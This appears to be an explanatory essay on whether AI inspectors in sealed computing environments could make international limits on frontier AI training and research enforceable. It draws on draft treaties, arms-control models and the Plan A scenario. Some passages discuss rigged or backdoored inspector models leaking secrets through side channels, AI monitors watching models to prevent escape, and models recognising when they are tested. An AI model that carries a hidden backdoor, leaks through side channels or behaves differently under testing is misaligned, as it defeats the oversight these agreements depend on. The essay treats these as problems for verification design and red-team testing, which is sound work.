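# Would AI-enabled verification make limits on frontier AI development enforceable?

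## What it means to limit AI development, check the limit and enforce it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict how far or how fast developers may push these systems, because they fear catastrophic accidents or misuse. In 2026 the idea spread to AI companies. In July 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count global competition and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles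 to slowing down.

A limit is any agreed restriction of this sort. Whether rivals who do not trust each other could enforce one depends a good deal on how developers build these models and which parts of the work leave traces outsiders can see.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a computer program with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the main stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through the program, while thousands of specialised chips repeatedly calculate the error in its predictions and adjust the weights to reduce it. Post-training is further training on selected examples and tasks, which turns the raw predictor into a model that can answer questions or write software. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Meanwhile, researchers experiment with better methods for the next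 model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the field's usual shorthand that progress depends on compute (processing power), data and algorithms.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. He concludes that governments would find it much easier to stop the training of a dangerous model than to contain one that already exists.

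Compute is the only one of the three drivers that an outsider can see. Anyone can copy data, and a researcher can memorise an algorithm. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Chips are physical, and in large numbers they need buildings, electricity and cooling. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the H100 is a common unit for comparing clusters) draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that such a cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where its cooling towers would look distinctly odd from a satellite. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A government can therefore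 start from factory and sales records to work out how many chips a rival owns.

Small clusters are harder to see, though, because a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. Even at a huge data centre, visible features such as cooling towers reveal little about whether the site is doing forbidden training or serving customers, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods notes.

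### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a cap on training compute, which forbids any training run above a set number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, sets the cap at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP); other drafts allow up to a thousand times more. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would reach the 10^24 cap in a little over a day.

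Developers under a cap can still make progress through better data and algorithms, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In the estimates Barnett collects, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run just under the cap two years after signing would match one that took 9 to 3,600 times as much compute on the day of signing. The range is very wide, but even the low end would greatly weaken a cap within a few years.

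The draft treaty therefore restricts research that advances frontier capabilities or would undermine the checking. The second category includes research on decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many small sites so that no single site looks suspicious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves open the hard question of exactly where the banned area should begin.

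A limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors would slow development without stopping it. It addresses a newer worry. Companies increasingly use their own models to write the code and run the experiments behind the next generation, and if this feedback loop speeds up, capabilities could grow faster than people can supervise. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, suggests that such a limit might include a maximum time that AI agents may work on their own, or a rule that no AI system may start a training run.

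A full pause halts all work that would make the frontier more capable, but proposals called pauses often cover less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block every training run past a critical threshold, which by Finke's reasoning is still a cap. To freeze the frontier, a pause would also have to cover post-training and research. It need not stop people from using existing models. Barnett's version of restraint, for instance, allows this so long as those models are not catastrophically dangerous.

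Breaches of these limits leave different traces. Breaking a compute cap takes large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, while breaking a research ban or a speed limit may show up only in code, experiment logs and internal messages, which companies and governments least want a rival to read.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification is gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping to a limit. Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent, stop, reverse or punish a violation. If a town's speed camera catches every speeding driver but no one collects the fines, verification is perfect but there is no enforcement, and drivers will soon learn that they can speed without penalty. If the town instead has heavy fines but no camera, it can't tell whom to fine.

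People who write about AI agreements tend to focus on detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves enforcement out of scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Those who do discuss enforcement mostly describe a series of escalating responses. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and Barnett adds that in extreme cases states might need military force to disrupt a project. Finke contrasts sanctions with an arrangement in which the signatories jointly hold cryptographic keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. He does not count on this arrangement, and without it he expects states to comply mainly because getting caught would damage their reputation.

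As the shared keys show, one device can sometimes both check a limit and enforce it, much as an engine governor keeps a lorry under the speed limit without fines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly notes that because chips are physical, whoever controls the supply can both count and withhold them.

### What an AI inspector is

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines confidential material for the parties to an agreement and releases only a verdict on compliance: compliant, violation or unclear.

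The nearest thing to a working design is a sealed computing environment like the one *Auditor in a box* describes. Certain processors can run a program in isolation, keep the data encrypted, and produce evidence of exactly which code ran. The two sides first agree on and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the steps (which may include calls to a language model) and the outputs to release. The private data then go into the sealed environment, and only the agreed output comes out. In an arms-control setting, the inspected state would load its training logs and source code, and the verifying state would see one of three words. A single verdict would carry at most about 1.6 bits of information, so even an inspector that a hostile power had secretly rigged could leak very little through it.

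Human inspectors have done verification work for decades, on a modest scale. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control at Uppsala University, counts about 3,000 verification activities a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency, across more than 1,300 facilities. A human inspector can walk the floor, question staff and notice when something feels wrong, but nobody can make her forget the trade secrets she has read. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that drawback. It proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to logs and communications inside each other's companies. AI agents would help them sift the material, but the inspectors would still see the secrets.

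A tamper-proof chip has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It could report where it is, how much power it draws or how much data it exchanges with other chips, and it would give away little else. But it also reveals little about what a computation is for. The UN board cautions that power meters and bandwidth monitors fitted to existing chips cannot attest to what is going on inside the computation. Meter readings cannot establish whether a particular experiment counts as banned research, because that requires something that can read the code.

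An AI inspector is meant to read as a person can while revealing as little as a chip would. The hardware problem remains, because the inspector has to run on chips that neither side can rig, and the UN board doubts that today's sealed environments are secure against everything a state could try.

### What has to hold for a limit to be enforceable

Even an excellent inspector is only one part of an enforceable limit. Eight things have to be true:

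1. An inspector can check the limit. Its wording turns on facts that somebody can establish, such as a count of operations, and does not hang on a phrase like "dangerous research" that each side reads in its own way.
2. Both sides want it. Each government prefers a world in which both hold back to one in which both race.
3. Each state admits the inspector, which means opening confidential records to a system that its rival also trusts.
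4. The system exists in time. Engineers have built, tested and installed it before developers reach the capability that worried everyone.
5. The inspector catches violations at declared sites, the data centres and laboratories that each state has reported to the others.
6. The parties find covert projects at undeclared sites, and find them with enough warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the violator gaining what it sought.
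7. The parties judge alarms correctly. They can tell a real breach from a false alarm while the accused state denies everything.
8. A proven violation draws a response that stops the work or costs the violator more than it gained.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries mathematically, using several of these elements: voluntary entry, costly monitoring, secret advances and credible responses. In the model, cooperation holds when the monitoring needed to deter secret advances costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

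Suppose an adviser thinks each of the eight conditions is 90% likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. At 95% each, it rises to 66%. To be 90% confident that all eight hold, the adviser would need to be nearly 99% confident in each. If seven conditions are at 90% and one is at 50%, the chance that all eight hold is 24%.

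The 43% figure illustrates how the odds shrink when many conditions must all hold, but it is not a forecast, because the conditions are not independent. If each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

Some of the links raise the figure. Barnett reasons that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to follow through on enforcement. Strong political will would also give inspectors access and pay for the engineering. But one failure can cause others. In Barnett's map of how restraint could collapse, a state's refusal to accept verification makes it harder to find existing chips, track new ones and trust the monitoring devices. If a cheat can fool those devices, other states have a reason to refuse verification. Weak deterrence can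 cause research bans to fail.

More intrusive inspections catch more violations but are harder for governments to accept. Gan also shows that as the world's stock of compute grows during a pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves other parties less time to respond. In one of his worked examples, cooperation lasts only until month 18.9.

Meeting one condition well can sometimes make up for falling short on another. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centres can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which states switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. This requires no AI inspector, but the states lose all the income from those chips.

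## The argument that AI inspectors would make limits enforceable

David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments paused training today, they would probably have to shut their data centres down, because the technical tools for checking a running data centre are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres run again, which he thinks would make a treaty cheaper and so more likely.

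Optimists hope that AI inspectors will be among those tools. They reason that rival states would often both benefit from restraint, but that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one would expose the other's secrets. An AI inspector could examine just as much and report almost nothing, so it could support agreements that human inspectors cannot.

### Why rivals refuse inspection

Two states that both stop building weapons can keep the same balance of power and save money, yet they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect it. But inspections can also make a state less secure, since an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons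 also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

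The most important case for optimists is the INF Treaty, the Cold War agreement that banned intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet negotiators held two rounds of talks, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the later round to a change in how severe the two sides thought the trade-off was. If they are right, easing the trade-off can produce an agreement where there was none. But the case is not a clean test, because relations between the superpowers were also improving.

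The trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for something innocent, and when it takes place near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. A cap on training compute resembles the ban on production. A ban on certain AI research is more like the ban on bomb-making, because evidence of the research is mixed in with the developer's trade secrets. AI inspectors would therefore matter most for research bans and speed limits.

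### The trade-off in numbers

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret (the inspected state) and another that watches it (the verifying state). The chance that the verifying state notices a secret programme in a given period is *m*. Spies and satellites alone give some chance of detection, and *m* rises as the inspected state allows more access. An agreement has to pass two tests.

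The first is that cheating must not pay. Let *S* be the surplus, the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let *T* be how much better off the inspected state would be if it succeeded in arming than if its rival punished it. An attempt costs *k* (adjusted for discounting) and succeeds with probability *λ* in each period. Success becomes visible at once and ends the agreement, and so does detection. The inspected state will comply if

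(*λ* + *m*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λT* − *k*.

The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 20%. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9. For the expected loss to be at least as large, *m* has to be 87.5% or more.

The other test is that the verifying state must not gain too much from what it sees. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and start arming openly, which is worth 9 to it in this example. The agreement must therefore give it at least 9 of the surplus of 10, and the verifying state can keep at most 1. Let *E*(*m*) be the military advantage that the verifying state picks up from inspection at level *m*. If *E*(*m*) is more than 1, it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. In symbols,

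*E*(*m*) ≤ *S* − (*λT* − *k*).

Now suppose that spies and satellites catch half of all attempts, and that with human inspectors each additional 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.8 to the verifying state's advantage. That advantage reaches 1 when *m* is 62.5%, so the inspected state cannot safely allow closer inspection. But deterrence requires an *m* of 87.5%, where the advantage would be 3. No level of monitoring satisfies both sides, so they keep racing even though an agreement would leave both better off.

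These figures are only illustrative. They also leave out an effect in the original model, where exposure weakens the inspected state in any later conflict. If the inspected state loses as much as its rival gains, including this effect would add at most 2.5 points to the required detection rate wherever the exposure is small enough to tolerate.

### Read everything, report little

In this example, closer inspection always means more exposure. An AI inspector could avoid this by reading more, which would make it more likely to catch a violation, without letting more information leave the room.

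The core of the idea is a sealed computing environment that runs only a program both sides have approved. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how records could reach it. While a data centre runs, the inspected state stores detailed records of the work and gives the verifying state a cryptographic commitment to each one, a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the record's contents but would no longer match if anyone edited the record. Later, the verifying state picks records at random, and the inspected state has to load them into the sealed environment. The design protects the environment by repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment, so neither side has to trust the other's digital hardware.

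An ordinary program inside the environment could count the operations used in a training run, but the AI inspector's job is to judge whether an experiment belongs to a banned line of research. After it gives its verdict, the operators erase the inspector and its copies of the records, a safeguard that no human expert can offer.

AI can also read far more than people can. If 1% of the records contain evidence of a violation, a random sample of 207 has an 87.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of human inspectors could read that many. If only one record in 10,000 contains evidence, the sample has to be about 20,800 for the same chance. Inspectors can prove a violation with a single file, but they need a very wide search to show convincingly that none occurred. This is one reason why it is hard to prove that something did not happen, which *Verification for International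 AI Governance* (2025) lists among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. Sampling does not help, however, if the AI inspector fails to recognise the evidence or if the inspected state never recorded the forbidden work.

Even weekly verdicts over ten years would carry only about 820 bits in total, or roughly 100 characters of text. A rigged inspector could still pass on a useful hint about a training method in that space, and the machine might leak much more through its power use or radio emissions.

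### The same case with an AI inspector

Suppose an AI inspector cuts the exposure to a tenth, so that each 10 points of detection gives the verifying state an advantage of 0.08 instead of 0.8. The advantage is then 0.3 at the required 87.5% detection rate and 0.4 at perfect detection, both below the limit of 1. Any detection rate of 87.5% or higher therefore satisfies both sides, and an agreement is possible.

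A smaller cut in exposure, of about two thirds, would also be enough in this example. That helps the optimists' case, because an AI inspector would not need to be perfectly sealed.

The detection rate leaves less room for error. If the AI inspector catches only 80% of attempts to cheat, the expected loss from cheating is 8.4 and the expected gain is 9, so there is no agreement even if the inspector leaks nothing.

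Coe and Vaynman go further, concluding that if monitoring revealed nothing beyond whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating might be. With perfect monitoring, the verifying state would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of racing. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the optimists, and it partly answers the complaint that detection does not punish anyone. In the model, a violator is punished when the agreement ends and its rival resumes competing.

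The result assumes that a cheat has only a modest chance of succeeding before the other side can react. If the prize in the example rises from 50 to 56, the expected gain from one attempt becomes 10.2, which is more than the whole surplus, so even a perfect inspector could not deter it. This is a real concern for AI, because a violator might gain a great deal in a short time. A state that has slowed its own AI work may also need months to regain its pace, in which case signing the agreement did put it at a disadvantage.

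The model also leaves out the cost of monitoring and the possibility of false alarms, both of which would matter in practice. It does include the possibility that monitors miss a violation.

### Who makes the argument

People who work on AI verification know this trade-off well. *Verification for International AI Governance* puts it first among the challenges but still concludes that verification may be workable. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, suggest that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks.

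Support for the claim that AI itself could ease the trade-off is more cautious. Scher and Thiergart write that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a rival's models and check complex properties without leaking sensitive information. They call this "very useful" but say it depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

Two of their other judgements suggest which developments they need. First, they consider the science of evaluating AI models so young that many important properties may remain impossible to check, even in a perfectly secure environment. Second, they think it is probably feasible, with a few years of work, to make AI systems like those of 2024 refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement, but that this may be extremely difficult for more capable systems. An AI inspector would face the same problem, because it has to apply the agreed rule faithfully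 even when the developer it is inspecting has a strong incentive to mislead it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as the developer claims, checking that declared models, data and code have the required properties, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. An AI inspector would help most with checking properties. It could do little to find a hidden data centre, because nobody would give it that centre's records.

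They propose six layers of evidence, three from hardware (security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters) and three from people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). AI inspectors are not one of the layers, but they could do some of the confidential analysis that the hardware layers require. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. They also worry that verification could concentrate information and power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action the equipment makes possible.

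### What Plan A asks of AI inspectors

The most detailed proposal for an enforceable limit is Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published in July as the scenario *AI 2040*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) does not arrive until 2040.

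Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They then trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into licensed data centres called whitesites. Each country may send auditors to the other's whitesites. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on training and selling models there, under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. The plan aims to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can, and it is backed by a threat called mutually assured compute destruction.

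This plan relies mainly on chip tracking for verification, so that each side knows how much computing power the other has and where it is. Human auditors visit chip factories and data centres to check that the chips go where they should and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. That equipment, which its supporters think could be ready in one to two years, shows each government what the other's data centres are doing.

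AI systems have a different job, which is mainly to stop an unreliable model from escaping or causing harm. AIs from other companies and countries watch the advanced models at work inside the data centres and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. These AIs could presumably also notice a state breaking the rules, but the agreement does not depend on it.

Plan A also avoids the need to read secrets without revealing them, because it removes most of the secrets by requiring AI companies to publish their research. Every government could then see what the others have discovered. If the two countries would accept this, a sealed AI inspector would add fairly little. It would be more useful if they refused to publish their research but would let a machine read it.

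Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes that Plan A would free the two states from having to trust each other. They would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying computations, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections to spy. A good AI inspector would reduce the fear of spying and some of the reliance on human inspectors, but the states would still have to trust most of the rest, as well as the AI inspector itself.

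In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose verifying a slowdown through companies' own logs of how they use their chips. They judge the basic method too weak to withstand firms with a strong reason to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

### The premises, and how to test them

The argument for AI inspectors needs all of the following premises, and any of them could be false. In several of the tests, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tries to defeat the system.

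| Premise | Test | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of exposure is what stops governments from agreeing | Ask officials whether they would sign if inspection revealed only a verdict | They still refuse |
| The limit is clear enough for a verdict | Give the same records to several inspectors that different teams have built | The inspectors disagree |
| The records are genuine and complete | Have a red team forge or leave out records of a real training run | The verdict is "compliant" |
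| The inspector catches enough violations and rarely accuses the innocent | Mix known violations into ordinary records and count misses and false alarms | Cheating would still pay, or false alarms outnumber real breaches |
| Only the verdict gets out | Plant a secret in the records and have a red team try to recover it, including from power use and radio emissions | The red team learns more than the verdict |
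| Neither state can rig the inspector | Let one team hide a backdoor in the model and ask another to find it | The second team misses it |
| Governments will act on a bare verdict | Run a crisis exercise in which the accused state denies everything | Officials will not act without seeing the evidence |

Engineers could start the five technical tests in an ordinary commercial data centre without waiting for a treaty. The premises about governments are harder to test, because officials may act differently in a crisis than they said they would in an exercise.

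The premise about fear of exposure also has the weakest support from history. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforceability matters only once rivals are open to a deal in principle. Vaynman's own later book, published in 2026, finds that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If so, a better inspector might go unused for years until political conditions allow a deal.

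## Writing a limit that an inspector can check

The drafters of a limit have to replace a goal, such as preventing dangerously powerful AI, with a claim that inspectors can check against evidence, such as that no training run at a site used more than 10^24 FLOP. The claim never matches the goal exactly, because a state might stay under the threshold and still build a dangerous system, or exceed it while training a harmless one.

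*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, makes this replacement twice. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training. They also define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. The parties avoid the need for that test by agreeing to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only that someone exceeded the limits.

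### The numbers in the draft treaty

The treaty has two pillars, chip controls and research restrictions. The chip controls come down to a few numbers.

| What a party does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Trains a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the code, data and expected FLOP beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
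| Trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Gives an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training | Banned |
| Keeps a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Declare it within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and accept monitoring |

The 10^24 FLOP cap was already below the frontier when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Many of these models have publicly downloadable weights that no treaty could recall, so the drafters settled for a separate cap on training them further.

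The register limits how quickly an unregistered cluster could reach the training thresholds. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that calls for monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24, the banned level. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the registration limit by accident.

Some of the draft's definitions close loopholes. Chips can do more operations per second if each number has fewer digits, so the draft counts either the raw total or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also treats machines that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different places.

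### What an inspector would have to see

To check a compute cap, the inspector multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and running time, then compares the result with the developer's logs. Evidence from outside the company can expose false logs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the energy reaching a data centre gives a rough estimate of the operations it performs, although the estimate may be too coarse to catch small violations. A rough estimate is good enough if the cap is far below the level that worries people. The inspector still has to know that the chips were training a model and not serving customers, and the parties have to agree on how to count training runs, such as whether ten successive runs on the same model are one run.

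To check compliance with a research ban, the inspector has to understand what the work means. She would need code, experiment logs, research plans, training data and perhaps the researchers' conversations with AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways of checking, from whistleblowers to sting operations. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence and exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. But a cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for any other model.

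The drafters have two answers to this. An international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which parties must monitor, and "banned" work. It would also keep a whitelist of approved techniques, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. The inspector would then check whether every method in the code is on the list, instead of having to predict whether a method will advance AI. A competent reviewer, human or AI, can often do this by reading the code.

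Inspectors could also test whether a model has improved more than the permitted compute and methods can explain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats an unexplained improvement only as grounds for further investigation, because nobody can predict well how much a given change in training will improve a model, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Whether inspectors can check a speed limit on self-improvement depends on which speed it limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions limits on the increase in capability per month. To check one, inspectors would need access to every model the company uses internally and a measure of capability that both sides accept. Ord calls measuring intelligence "extremely thorny", and recent models of self-improvement often avoid the problem by tracking efficiency instead.

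His analysis suggests a simpler quantity to limit, the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. He shows that capability cannot grow to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. A minimum interval between generations would rule that out, and an inspector could check it from the start dates of training runs. This limit would still allow very fast growth. With a 90-day minimum, a developer could build about four generations a year. If each were twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year; if the gains themselves doubled each time (2, 4, 8, 16), it would rise 1,024-fold. The parties would also have to agree on what a generation is, since a developer can improve a system continuously through many small updates.

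Checking a rule that no AI system may start a training run on its own requires another kind of evidence, a record of who gave each command. Only the developer holds that record, and an inspector could not use power meter readings to show that it was false. The compute cap is the easiest of the three kinds of limit to check, because a developer hiding a violation would have to falsify physical evidence as well as paperwork.

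### How the threshold sets the warning time

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, where "early" means before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. If the limit is a compute cap, we can calculate how early the warning could come.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about a third of the chip's peak), would do 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 8 hours and 10^26 in about 33 days.

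Let *D* be the training compute the violator wants, *L* the legal limit, *r* the cluster's speed and *d* the delay before the other parties learn that the run has crossed the limit. The warning time is then

(*D* − *L*) / *r* − *d*.

If the violator wants 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, instant detection leaves nearly the full 33 days before the model is finished. A limit of 5 × 10^25 would leave half of that, and a limit of 10^26 would leave none, because the inspectors could prove a breach only once the model was finished. A low limit gives inspectors more time, but it also bans or burdens many harmless models.

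The delay before the alarm matters just as much, since a two-week delay leaves only 19 days. A register that the parties update every 90 days is far too slow to be the alarm, because the cluster could start and finish the run between two updates. The draft treaty relies instead on continuous monitoring at declared sites. Cluster size also matters. A million chips would finish the run in a little over three days, so a cap on training runs gives little protection if the parties may build clusters of any size.

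### What wears a threshold out

The calculation assumes that the violator needs 10^26 FLOP, but that figure falls as developers find better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If nothing slowed this progress, the warning time under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would shrink as follows, for the same cluster and with instant detection.

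| Yearly gain in efficiency | Warning time at signing | After one year | No warning left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33 days | 16 days | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 33 days | 3 days | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 33 days | 8 hours | 14 months |

No single row deserves much weight. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies often do not publish their training compute, benchmarks go out of date, and some estimates rest on a handful of models. The highest estimates come from work such as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty also originated. That study follows the cheapest model to reach each level on an index of test scores. Still, even at the slowest rate listed, the warning time halves in a year.

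Computation at the time of use also makes the threshold less effective. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, generating many answers and keeping the best, or building software around it so that it works as an agent. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level capability in this way. Barnett's *The Closing Window* offers some reassurance by arguing that if dangerous capability takes a great deal of computation at the time of use, it will need large clusters, which the parties already monitor.

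Developers can also start from someone else's model. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that is under 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A run near that size would need approval under the draft treaty, but it would be well below the ban at 10^23 FLOP.

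Training spread over many small sites threatens the threshold differently, by hiding the operations from whoever is counting them.

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. A lower cap would also mean registering smaller clusters. If the cap fell to 10^23 FLOP, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in 73 days instead of two years, and the parties would have to register anyone who owned two H100s to restore the two-year margin. After a few more cuts they would be monitoring home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it were possible.

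### Why chip counts cannot verify a research ban

The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress itself, which is the purpose of the draft treaty's second pillar. The evidence that most challenges this approach comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, a finding that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites as a central difficulty in verifying such restrictions. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have blocked only about half of the improvements.

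A group of that size would not appear anywhere in the draft treaty's system. Eight chips are half the number an owner may keep without registering, and the total computing involved, around 10^21 FLOP, is a tenth of the level a developer must report. Eight H100s could do that much computing in about 35 hours at the speed the drafters assume. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. By an estimate the draft cites, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

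Barnett counted only the experiments that the papers reported, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more sparingly than the researchers he studied, who had plenty, and this would bias his estimate in the opposite direction.

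Two findings make a ban look somewhat easier to enforce. The computing power used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year, and if this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which the register would cover. Some methods also show their full advantage only at scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A secret team with eight chips may therefore misjudge which of its ideas are valuable, and it has to train a large model to get the full benefit of a good one. Inspectors could spot a method that is not on the whitelist if the team trains at a declared site, but they would not see the code at an undeclared one.

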